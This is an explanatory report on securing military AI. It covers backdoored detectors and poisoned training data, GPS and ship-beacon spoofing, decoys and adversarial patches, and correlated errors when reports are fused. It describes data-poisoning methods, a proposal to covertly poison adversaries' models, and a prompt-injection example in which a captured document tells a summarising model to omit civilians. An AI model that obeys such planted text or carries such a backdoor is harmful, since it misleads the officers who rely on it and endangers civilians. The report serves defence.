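Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. A vehicle detector may learn from a few thousand images that an army collected and labelled itself, so the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need. An outsider would also find it harder to gain access to those images than to a web page. However, developers often fine-tune a detector that someone else trained on their own images, and any backdoor in the original detector can carry over to theirs.

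In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors in object detectors without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Simple triggers were fragile, though. When the researchers trained a detector with the trigger in one corner of the picture and then tested the trigger in 144 positions, the attack succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average. Changing the trigger's size also weakened the attack. A drone films vehicles from many distances and angles, so this fragility would hamper a crude attack in the field. But defenders should not rely on it, because the researchers also built a much more effective version that tolerates such changes.

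The evidence for signal models comes from simulation. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) studied a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*. With 5 per cent of the training signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at the noise level they tested. The simulated attacker distorted the signals in the transmitter, before anyone recorded them, so a hash or signature made at the receiver would have certified the distorted version. The attack also required false labels, so a defender might also stop it by keeping labelling under separate control.

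None of these experiments involved a fielded weapon system. According to *SABER*, DARPA's web page on the red-team programme described earlier, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

### Defences from the data source to the fielded model

The first defence is to choose sources carefully. NSA advises developers to use authoritative sources where they can, and to ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. Suppliers can still miss poisoned data, so certification does not rule it out. Public image collections are particularly risky because many are just lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address controls the image it leads to. Buying enough of them to poison a dataset costs about $1,000, or in some cases $60.

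Once the data arrive, the team computes a hash of every image together with its label and signs the list of hashes. The hash has to cover the label because someone could change "launcher" to "lorry" without altering the image file. Before each training run, software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. NSA recommends stopping the run and auditing the whole database if its certificate fails the check.

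Datasets also change for legitimate reasons, such as when someone corrects a label or crops an image. Under the guidance, the person who makes a revision signs it, and the database stores the new version as a separate entry rather than overwriting the old one. The team training a model should record which dataset version it used. If the team discovers in June that an enemy compromised a labelling contractor in March, it can list every model trained on the contractor's work. An insider can still sign a false revision, but the signature identifies the account that made it.

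Training and test data need different custodians, because someone who can edit both can plant an error in the training set and mark it as correct in the test set. NSA asks only that the two sets not overlap, which does not prevent this. In TrojAI, IARPA's research programme on backdoors, competing teams submitted their detection software to independent testers, who ran it on models the teams had never seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes this separation as crucial to blind testing. An army could do the same by giving the test images to an office outside the development team.

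Software can screen for poisoned data that has got past these controls by flagging unusual images, near-duplicates and labels that don't fit. This should catch careless attacks, but it probably would not have caught the number lists of Clarke and colleagues, since each list looked normal.

Developers can also scan the finished model for planted triggers. TrojAI's teams mostly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical oddities, which is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off an error. It did better as the models grew, but it needed much more computing power. False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models also learn bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that resemble planted triggers.

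A scan that finds no backdoor is weak evidence that a model is safe. One test applied four detectors with perfect scores on language models to 12 models whose backdoors worked less consistently, and the worst result was close to guessing. Detectors in an earlier round lost little accuracy on such models, so the weakness varies. Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. If a scan finds a backdoor, replacing the model is therefore safer than repairing it.

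When a model passes its tests, the developers sign its file together with the dataset version and the test results, and devices in the field reject any file without a valid signature. Requiring signatures from two offices makes it harder for one insider to release a bad model. The NSA calls for validating a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it, so even a small update should go through the same tests.

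Each unit also needs an older model to return to, and the previous one may not be old enough. If poisoned data entered version 9 of the dataset and the team finds it after version 12, the models trained on versions 9 to 12 are all suspect, and the unit needs the one trained on version 8. The staff have to know that this model may not recognise vehicles that have appeared since. Further training on clean data is not a dependable substitute. When Souly and colleagues tried it, one type of backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

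### Retraining on data from the field

Armies have good reason to retrain their models on field data, since the weather changes and the enemy brings new vehicles. The NSA treats the growing mismatch between training data and live inputs, called data drift, as normal and advises regular updates. But in a war, the enemy partly controls the new training data because it decides which vehicles to show, where to park them and how to cover them.

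An enemy could corrupt the training data without breaking into any computer. If it moved covered launchers in columns of lorries for a month, and analysts labelled every vehicle in the drone footage as a lorry, the next version of the detector would learn that covered launchers are lorries. Every image would have a valid signature because the drones recorded real scenes. The labels would be wrong from the start, so the hashes and the append-only database would preserve the error.

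The detector's own mistakes can add to the problem. If busy staff confirm its labels with a quick click, and developers then train the next version on those labels, each version learns the errors of the one before it.

The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest poisoning. This rule is unreliable in war. The first snowfall changes every image overnight, and a patient attacker can poison data slowly enough that it looks like drift. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay by the US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti, recommends small, cumulative distortions for this reason.

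Field data therefore need stricter treatment than data from a firing range:

- New images stay in a separate store until someone has confirmed their labels with evidence other than the footage itself, such as a radar record of a launch or an inspection of the wreck. A vehicle that nobody can confirm gets the label "unknown".
- The team limits the number of images from any one place and period. A percentage limit is weaker because it grows with the dataset: 1 per cent of 100,000 images is 1,000.
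- Before release, the old and new models label the same archive of confirmed images, and a person examines the cases where they disagree.

The last check can reveal a change that doesn't show in the overall score. Suppose the two models disagree on 120 of 10,000 images, and 40 of those show launchers that the new model labels as lorries. Its overall score may still have risen because it is more accurate on snowy images. A person can review the 120 images in an afternoon and see the pattern.

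These controls slow down updates, and an outdated detector also makes mistakes. When an update is urgent, an army can photograph captured vehicles in the new conditions, since the enemy does not control those scenes. This does not work for vehicles the army has never captured.

### The proposal to poison an adversary's data

Writing in a personal capacity, Conti proposes that the United States use covert operations to gradually poison the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia, so that their drones might, for instance, misidentify American vehicles. The operations would fall under Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action, and would need a presidential finding and notice to Congress.

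He concedes that adversaries could do the same to the United States, which is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also concedes that a corrupted system might harm civilians, and that the adversary could blame Washington. To reduce these risks, he proposes careful targeting, legal oversight and triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

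Samuel White, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, raises more basic objections to data poisoning in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). Military and civilian systems share and reuse data, so poisoned data could spread to infrastructure or humanitarian systems and may be impossible to remove. Most poisoning would also happen in peacetime, before the law of armed conflict applies. White looks to the Martens Clause, an old principle for cases that no treaty covers, as a basis for restraint, though he accepts that it supplies no precise rules. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal article on countermeasures against AI, warns of an immense civilian toll if a countermeasure diverted fire from soldiers towards people at a market.

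The experiments also suggest that an attacker might not be able to control the result precisely. The same 5,000 examples produced either no German answers or 72 per cent German answers, depending on the rest of the training set, which an outside attacker usually can't see. An operation designed for a narrow military effect might do nothing or do more than its planners intended.

Conti thinks the surest but riskiest method is to recruit an engineer inside the adversary's AI programme. Defenders should expect an enemy to reach the same conclusion. The recruited engineer would hold valid keys, so the main obstacles would be a test set they cannot edit and a release they cannot sign alone.

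## Checking live inputs for deception

An enemy can deceive a sensor without recruiting an engineer or accessing the network. A signature protects data only after a device signs it, so a drone with a deceived camera or navigation receiver sends false readings signed with its own valid key. To catch this, staff or software have to check each reading against something the enemy can't easily falsify at the same time, such as the laws of motion or data from a different type of sensor.

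### Satellite-navigation signals

A GPS receiver measures how long the signals from several satellites take to arrive. Each signal carries the time it left and the satellite's orbit, so the receiver can compute

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − time of departure).

A GPS receiver can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error from its distances to four satellites. Spoofing means sending false signals or reports that pass for real ones. A GPS spoofer imitates all the satellites at once, so the receiver calculates a wrong position even though it is working correctly.

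In the two weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, interference disrupted the navigation of thousands of vessels in the Persian Gulf, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*. Screens showed supertankers circling on dry land. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, is "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. Experienced crews noticed the fault and steered by eye and radar. The worse problem was that each ship's navigation receiver also feeds its automatic identification system (AIS), a radio beacon that broadcasts the ship's identity, position and speed. Genuine beacons were sending false positions, so captains could not tell from their charts where the other ships were. A soldier's tablet with a spoofed receiver would report a friendly unit in the wrong place in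 the same way, and the report would still carry a valid signature.

Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming, which drowns out the real signals. According to *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from the shipping association BIMCO, a jammed receiver loses satellites and raises an alarm, while a spoofed one shows the normal number of satellites and often raises no alarm. The signs of spoofing are sudden jumps in position, unrealistic speeds, an unexpected change in the time, and a radar picture that no longer lines up with the coast on the chart. Another sign is that several receivers show the same wrong position, so a second receiver of the same type is a poor check on the first.

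Galileo, the European navigation system, has offered a partial defence since July 2025. Its authentication service, OSNMA, protects the navigation message, the part of the signal that describes the satellite's orbit and clock. The satellite sends a short code computed from the message with a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver stores the code until the key arrives, confirms that the key comes from Galileo, and recomputes the code to check that it matches. A forger would need the key before the satellite publishes it.

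The distance a receiver calculates to a satellite, however, depends on when the signal arrives as well as on the message. If an attacker replays a satellite's genuine signal a microsecond late, the satellite seems about 300 metres further away, even though the message is authentic. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service does not prevent spoofing but helps receivers to identify unauthenticated data. The Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes another service, still being tested, that authenticates the ranging signal itself. The satellites encrypt one component of their signal, and receivers download matching pieces of the code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet published. These receivers hold no secret that an enemy could capture, but they need the downloads, which is a drawback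 when an enemy is trying to disrupt the network.

Military GPS also relies on encrypted signals. American satellites broadcast the older P(Y) code and the newer M-code, which only receivers with secret keys can use. An outsider cannot forge these signals but can still jam them or try to rebroadcast them with a delay. Armies also have to protect the keys in every receiver they issue.

Many civilian receivers have no such protection. Humphreys told the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory that many ships and the built-in GPS receivers of all aircraft flying today use only the original civilian signal. But since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the European Union has needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA.

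A receiver that cannot authenticate GPS signals can still check for spoofing in other ways. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a spoofer usually transmits from one antenna, so an antenna that senses direction can distinguish them. The receiver can also compare GPS with dead reckoning, an estimate from the last known position, speed and heading. This can expose a sudden jump, such as a drone that flies at 30 metres a second appearing to move two kilometres in ten seconds. It may miss a slow drift, because the errors in dead reckoning also grow with time. A false drift of one metre a second adds up to 300 metres in five minutes. Signals from mobile-phone towers can provide a third estimate of position. Zak Kassas, an engineer at Ohio State University, and his laboratory used them to locate a vehicle to within a couple of metres on a drive of nearly five kilometres during deliberate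 GPS jamming. However, an army could not count on finding such towers intact at the front.

### Ship and aircraft identity broadcasts

AIS beacons and civil aircraft transponders broadcast an identity without any proof that it is real. Between August 2025 and February 2026, a Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights while transmitting the registration codes of other aircraft, according to a Reuters analysis in the Taipei Times (2026). It appeared mostly as a Belarusian cargo plane, but also as a British Typhoon fighter.

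The flight data showed three signs of deception. On 18 November the real cargo plane took off near Belarus while the drone was using its code over the South China Sea. On another flight the drone changed from the Typhoon's code to those of three other aircraft within about 20 minutes. It also flew geometric patterns over the same areas for hours, which cargo planes do not do. Software can look for one code in two places, a code that changes in flight, and movement that doesn't suit the claimed type of aircraft. The analysts who studied the flights thought the disguise probably wouldn't fully fool military radar but could waste time in a conflict.

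Physical plausibility is the easiest check because it needs only the reports themselves. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that in May 2026 about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, transmitting speeds of almost 50 knots while their positions did not change. A map shows that the location is on land, and a ship at 50 knots would move about 1.5 kilometres a minute.

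More convincing false data pass these tests. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships near the United Arab Emirates that seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. A ship heading for the strait is not unusual. The tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false because they didn't match the ships' reported headings or the movements of other vessels at the time. The check therefore has to compare reports with each other as well as examine each one individually.

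Data-cleaning software often deletes impossible points before they reach the model, which protects the model but destroys evidence of possible spoofing. A better design excludes these points from the calculation, logs them, and alerts staff when their number rises in one area.

BIMCO reports that attackers have placed fake AIS echoes near ships' courses to trick crews into turning or slowing down. It advises crews to prioritize radar and visual observation, because a ship that exists only as a broadcast reflects no radar waves. Crews can also check radar contacts against AIS, since a contact with no broadcast may be a vessel that has switched its beacon off.

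### Decoys, camouflage and misleading patterns

Iran's use of decoys in 2026 is the most important recent case, although the details are uncertain. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* attributes the account of the decoys to US intelligence assessments reported by the New York Times. The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes* reports that analysts believe many of the places the United States struck contained dummy installations. Neither article gives a count, so the share of strikes that hit decoys is unknown, as is the part AI detectors played in choosing those targets.

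Iran reportedly also used the opposite trick, disguising real launchers as lorries (Militarnyi, *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks*). If the brigade in the launcher case raises the score at which its detector reports a launcher, it will strike fewer decoys but miss more disguised launchers. Additional evidence about the vehicle can solve both problems, which changing the threshold cannot do.

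Camouflage can also exploit the way a detector learns. In spring 2026 Russian trucks appeared in occupied Ukraine with bold black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition of Ukrainian drones. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the detector was trained on. Developers could retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the pattern. A similar problem arose when Russia put tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, said that many vision models had difficulty recognising these aircraft as planes. Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work, so the only evidence for them is expert opinion.

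"A human can easily detect the disguise," Humphreys said of the stripes. Thermal cameras offer another check because paint patterns don't affect them, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* notes. A suspected decoy can be checked for signs that a wooden model lacks: a warm engine, fresh wheel tracks, movement and radio traffic. Each can be faked, for instance by using a heater to imitate a warm engine, but faking all of them costs more than building the decoy.

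Unlike ordinary camouflage, an adversarial patch is computed to make a particular model fail. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patches and photographed cars from the air. In the outdoor tests, the most dependable arrangement cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between about 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. The arrangement that did best in simulation was not the best outdoors. *STROKE* (2026) found a similar gap in a test of image classifiers, where an attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time on digital files but 46 per cent of the time on photographs of the altered images.

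These figures show that the threat is real, but they are a poor measure of how large it would be in war. Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, an older public model, while an enemy would usually have to guess. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) makes the same point about most demonstrations of this kind. However, an enemy may have months to experiment and can learn from which vehicles survive.

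Having a person look at the picture remains a good check. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of how people judge altered images, found that even images optimised to fool several models did not pass for unaltered ones. This check helps only if an officer sees the picture, and officers have no reason to look when the display shows a yellow box and a score, or when the detector reports nothing because the pattern worked. Software can prompt them to look by flagging any vehicle that the detector recognises in some frames and loses in others, or that radar picks up and the detector misses.

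### Text for language models

Language models that summarise reports or social media posts can pass on planted claims. During the war with Iran, posts that often included a video of a tank inflating claimed that Iran had 900,000 inflatable dummies. The video was an AI fake, according to The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026). A claim like this could protect real launchers. If a system summarised such posts for the brigade, an officer might dismiss the vehicle by the farm road as a dummy.

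A second claim shows how a rumour gains apparent support. Images that looked like satellite photographs showed bombed outlines of aircraft painted on the ground as decoys. ProPakistani's *Iran Reportedly Use Decoys of F-14 Fighter Jets to Trick US-Israel Airstrikes* (2026) repeated the story but qualified almost every statement with "reportedly". If a summariser drops that word, the rumour reads as an established fact. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found SynthID watermarks identifying the images as AI-generated, and found no confirmation from any Iranian authority.

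A watermark clearly identifies an image as AI-generated, but a missing watermark proves little because many image generators don't add them. A claim can also be true even if the image supporting it is fake. The National describes an AI mock-up of damage to a US naval base in Bahrain that turned out to show "pretty much exactly what happened", in the words of Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes. Checking a claim therefore means finding its earliest source and looking for evidence from outside the same chain of posts. If the claim concerns a place, a new satellite or drone image may settle it.

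A language model receives its operator's instruction and the material to summarise as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a captured document contains a planted instruction to leave out any mention of civilians, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can happen even when the document is genuine and has an unbroken record of who captured and scanned it.

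The sign is a difference between the summary and the original, which an officer who reads only the summary can't see. Three precautions help:

- The model fills in fixed fields, such as place, time and speaker, and supplies a quotation for each. Ordinary software then confirms that the quotation occurs in the original. This exposes invented content but not omissions.
- The system summarises the text again with one passage removed at a time. If removing a sentence that contains no military facts changes the rest of the summary, a person reads that sentence.
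- The summariser has no permission to edit the target database or start a fire mission, so a successful instruction can corrupt a summary but not act on it.

None of these precautions would catch an enemy operator who reads a false script over the radio. The staff would have to compare the intercept with other evidence, such as the transmitter's location or any signs that the launcher is preparing to fire.

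### Disagreement between models

Another possible check is to give several models the same data and treat disagreement as a warning. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested part of this idea at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Rowe assumes that attackers usually prepare their data to fool a neural network, and that the same data will seldom fool a second model.

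The team used a week of AIS records from US coastal waters in December 2021. They discarded unusable records, including 37,678 that implied a speed above 100 knots, and built 15,590 ship tracks from the rest. They trained eight standard methods to predict ship type from features of each track, such as average speed, length, and ratio of width to length. They then altered the features in steps and measured how far each method's accuracy fell. *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (Rowe, Lipow and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account, but lists nine methods.

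| Method | Effect of the altered data |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | Little or no effect |
| Bayesian network | Fairly resistant |
| Decision table | Fairly resistant, but accuracy dropped by nearly 90% in extreme cases |
| Single decision tree | About average |
| Logistic models and naive Bayes | Most severe losses |

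Some effects depended on the direction of the change. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, did about 70 per cent worse after the largest downward change than after an equal upward one. In a few tests, accuracy rose as the data became more distorted.

The random forest result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tested the methods on altered copies of the ship data used for training, and a random forest can largely memorise its training examples, which would explain the perfect starting score. Elsewhere in the project, the team reported 83.1 per cent accuracy, or 93.9 per cent after merging cargo ships with tankers. The researchers also altered the data in fixed steps, whereas a real attacker would search for the most damaging change.

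The study's most important limitation for the premise is that it did not count how often the methods disagreed. It showed that they have different weaknesses, which the check requires, but not how many deceptions a comparison would catch.

Research on transfer attacks, which are designed against one model and used on another, suggests that the premise is too optimistic. The usual test is to create altered inputs with one model and count how many fool others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) applies this test to a range of image models. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) built eight attacks against one neural network and tested them on fifteen models that detect hostile network traffic. The average success rate was 41 per cent. The best defence, a group of models trained on examples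 of such attacks, cut this to 3 per cent, though it may do worse against attacks unlike those in its training. Alatawi also cites earlier studies that disagree about whether combining models helps at all.

*STROKE* found moderate transfer between related image models and less between models with different architectures. Two detectors from the same family are therefore a weaker check than two from different families.

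Models can also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, about 0.38 to 0.65, between five models on calculation problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

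The same legal test shows that disagreement among models can be useful even when majority voting fails. The majority was wrong on 15.7 per cent of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent. So in about 90 per cent of the cases where the majority was wrong (14.1 out of 15.7), at least one model gave the right answer, and an alarm for any dissent would have sounded. The drawback is that the alarm would also sound on many questions that the majority gets right, because a group of 15 will often include a dissenter.

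In the launcher case, disagreement between two detectors is therefore a good reason to look again at the drone image. Agreement is weak evidence that the vehicle is real, because a wooden decoy that looks like a launcher may fool both detectors. A thermal camera or radar is likely to add more than a third image model because it measures something other than the vehicle's visible appearance.

### How many alarms are correct

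Every check in this section sometimes flags a true report, and when false reports are rare, most alarms can be mistaken. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reports are false, and that a check catches 90 per cent of false reports but also flags 5 per cent of true ones. It catches 9 of the 10 false reports and flags about 50 of the 990 true ones. Of the 59 or so alarms, only 9 are correct, or 15 per cent. In general,

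share of correct alarms = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of reports that are false, s is the share of false reports that the check catches, and f is the share of true reports that it flags by mistake.

If 1,000 reports arrive in an hour, the staff get almost one alarm a minute and find that five out of six are mistaken. They may soon start to dismiss every alarm. Deleting every flagged report automatically would be just as bad, since the system would lose 50 true reports to remove 9 false ones. An alarm should lead to another check or reduce the weight the system gives the report.

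Adding a second check with the same error rates allows operators to act only when both checks raise an alarm. If the checks' errors are independent, both flag 8.1 of the false reports and about 2.5 of the true ones, so about 77 per cent of the double alarms are correct. However, the pair catches only 81 per cent of the false reports, because each check misses some that the other finds. Acting on an alarm from either check catches 99 per cent of false reports but raises about 106 alarms, of which only 9 per cent are correct.

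The improvement to 77 per cent depends on independence. If the errors of the two checks have a correlation ρ, the chance that both flag the same true report is

f² + ρ·f·(1 − f),

and the same formula with s in place of f gives the chance that both catch a false one. The table shows the effect on the 1,000 reports.

| Correlation between the checks | False reports that both flag | True reports that both flag | Correct double alarms |
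|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 26.0 | 25% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the gain from adding a second check. With a correlation of 1, the second check repeats the first. Correlation arises whenever one cause affects both checks. Fog can make two cameras lose sight of the same real vehicle, so both raise a false alarm. A spoofer can feed false signals to the receivers of two drones, making their positions agree, so neither raises an alarm when it should. A team can measure the correlation by running both checks on reports already known to be true or false and counting how often both checks are wrong together.

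False reports can be far more common than the 1 per cent used as an illustration above. IUMI's *A new level of spoofed calls in Persian Gulf*, from an association of marine insurers, estimates that the spoofed share of reported port calls in the Gulf rose from 45 to 57 per cent in 2026. If 57 per cent of reports were false, about 96 per cent of the alarms from the single check described above would be correct. But about 12 per cent of the reports that raised no alarm would be false, compared with 0.1 per cent in the original example. An enemy who starts spoofing can cause such a change within an hour, so staff who have learned in quiet weeks that most alarms are mistaken should expect most to be correct during an attack.

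## Combining reports without double counting or trusting a compromised source

Data fusion combines reports from several sources, once they pass the checks on live inputs, into one estimate of where the vehicle is and what it is. Even when every source is honest, fusion can go wrong if the reports' errors are related, because the usual formulas assume that the errors are independent. It can also go wrong if one source is an insider with valid keys.

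### The rule for independent estimates

A tracker works from measurements that each contain some error, so it never has the vehicle's true position. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) defines estimation as inferring a system's state from such measurements, using a model of how the state changes and a model of how the state produces the measurements.

The standard deviation σ gives the typical size of an error, and its square is the variance. If two estimates x₁ and x₂ have independent errors, the best weighted average of them is

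x = σ² · (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²), with 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The inverse variances add, and each estimate gets weight in proportion to its inverse variance. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for any number of estimates in several dimensions, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance.

If two drones each locate the vehicle with a standard deviation of 10 m, each inverse variance is 0.01, the sum is 0.02, and the combined standard deviation is 7.1 m. If the second drone's standard deviation were 20 m, the combined standard deviation would be 8.9 m, with 80 per cent of the weight on the first drone. Combining the reports helps because independent errors partly cancel, since one drone may be wrong to the north while the other is wrong to the south. With n equally accurate drones, the standard deviation falls to σ/√n.

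For labels such as "launcher", the corresponding rule multiplies odds. A report favours "launcher" 9 to 1 if it is nine times as likely to arrive when the vehicle is a launcher as when it is something else. If the reports are independent,

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃,

where each L is the strength of one report.

### What double counting does to the numbers

A scout reports the vehicle's position with a standard deviation of 10 m. A neighbouring unit merges the report into its own track and passes the track on, and after a few more exchanges the scout's estimate arrives back at the scout's tablet under another unit's name. If the software treats every arrival as new and counts the estimate 16 times, it reports a standard deviation of 10/√16 = 2.5 m. The typical error is still 10 m, because the repeats add no new information. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian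 Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls this rumour propagation, which is also known as data incest.

The false precision makes the track hard to correct. Suppose another drone locates the vehicle 34 m further east, also with a standard deviation of 10 m. The two estimates should get equal weight, which would move the track 17 m. But because the track's standard deviation is wrongly given as 2.5 m, the new report gets only one seventeenth of the weight, and the track moves 2 m.

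Circulating data is only one cause of correlated errors between reports. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), on drones that track objects at sea, also lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and common models of how the objects move. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in systems with several agents.

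Most real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for normally distributed errors of equal size: if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k estimates are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 estimates are worth only four, so the correct standard deviation is 5 m. However many more arrive, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or five, which limits the precision to about 4.5 m.

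Double counting distorts labels even more, because the odds from independent reports multiply. Three independent reports that each favour "launcher" 9 to 1 together give 729 to 1. If all three only repeat what one image shows, the correct figure is still 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, treating them as independent gives a launcher probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 90 per cent. The gap is wider when launchers are rare. If only one in 100 long vehicles in the area is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same mistake gives 88 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

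### Shared origins in the launcher case

The advice to the brigade rests on five inputs, but only four are evidence of whether the vehicle is a launcher, since the fifth gives the positions of friendly units. If an analyst wrote the target database entry after seeing the vehicle shelters in the archived satellite image, the entry and the image count as one piece of evidence, which leaves three. The intercept may not be independent either. If the language model was given the target entry as background when it summarised the radio traffic, its summary may repeat the entry's claim about a missile unit.

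Two AI components can also read the same picture. An image detector labels the vehicle as a launcher, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, describes "a missile launcher under a tarpaulin". An officer sees two confirmations on the screen. The second component can correct the first if it misread the picture, but neither can correct for a picture that is itself misleading. If one in ten vehicles that look exactly like this is a decoy, the odds that this one is a real launcher are at most 9 to 1, even if both components read the picture perfectly.

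The two readers also tend to share errors, as language models do. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about ordinary photographs. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and the 17 models were worth only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. By the formula above, two models from different families would be worth about 1.3 independent ones, though this is a rough guide because errors on right-or-wrong answers are not normally distributed.

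Better models may not reduce this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among the more accurate models. In Bugaud's test, giving each family a single vote recovered 26 per cent of the questions on which the best model was right and the majority wrong, but it lost 1.5 percentage points on a much larger group of easy questions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

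The brigade's software should therefore combine everything that comes from one image into a single judgement before adding the intercept or the database entry. The screen should show one image with two readings, so that the officer does not count them as two sources.

### Language models that merge reports

When a language model merges reports, no formula is visible, and the model may treat repetition as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people, so the reports were the only evidence available. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93 per cent after a single report.

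A note that all the copies came from one wire story had no significant effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the claims, true or false, when the note was included. Without a note, it had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims from a single report. It evidently treated the note as a warning about the claim.

Stronger models can combine related reports correctly when given the necessary facts. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was and how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies from one source the weight of 2.9 independent reports. In the field, staff rarely know the degree of dependence, so they can't include it in the prompt.

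A common remedy for double counting is to instruct the model to count each source once. This is correct for pure copies, but three reports from one source may contain three separate observations. A scout who looks at the vehicle from three hills learns more than one who sends the same message three times. When the errors in each source's reports were independent, the two strongest models followed the instruction and typically gave probabilities about 0.2 away from the correct value. Without the instruction, they were almost exact.

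### Tracking the origin of each contribution

The most accurate remedy is to know which observations each estimate contains. The software can then remove the shared part before adding. Ahmed (2019), in *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations*, gives the general formula, which for a single position coordinate becomes

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² − 1/σ꜀²,

where σ꜀ is the standard deviation of the estimate based on the shared data alone. Suppose two units have each merged their own drone's 10 m report with the same scout's 10 m report. Each now has an estimate good to 7.1 m. Adding the inverse variances gives 5.0 m, which counts the scout twice. Subtracting the scout's contribution once gives 5.8 m, the right answer for three separate reports.

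Double counting is easy to avoid when only one path connects any two units, because each link only needs a record of what has already crossed it. But field networks have several paths so that they survive the loss of a radio. Ahmed notes that in such networks the software must track every item through all past mergers, which is cumbersome and takes a lot of computing. A unit can avoid some of this by sending its original observations, each with an identifier, and letting receivers discard duplicates, but this needs more radio capacity than sending one merged track. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends sending only what each new measurement adds to the previous estimate, since these additions are closer to independent.

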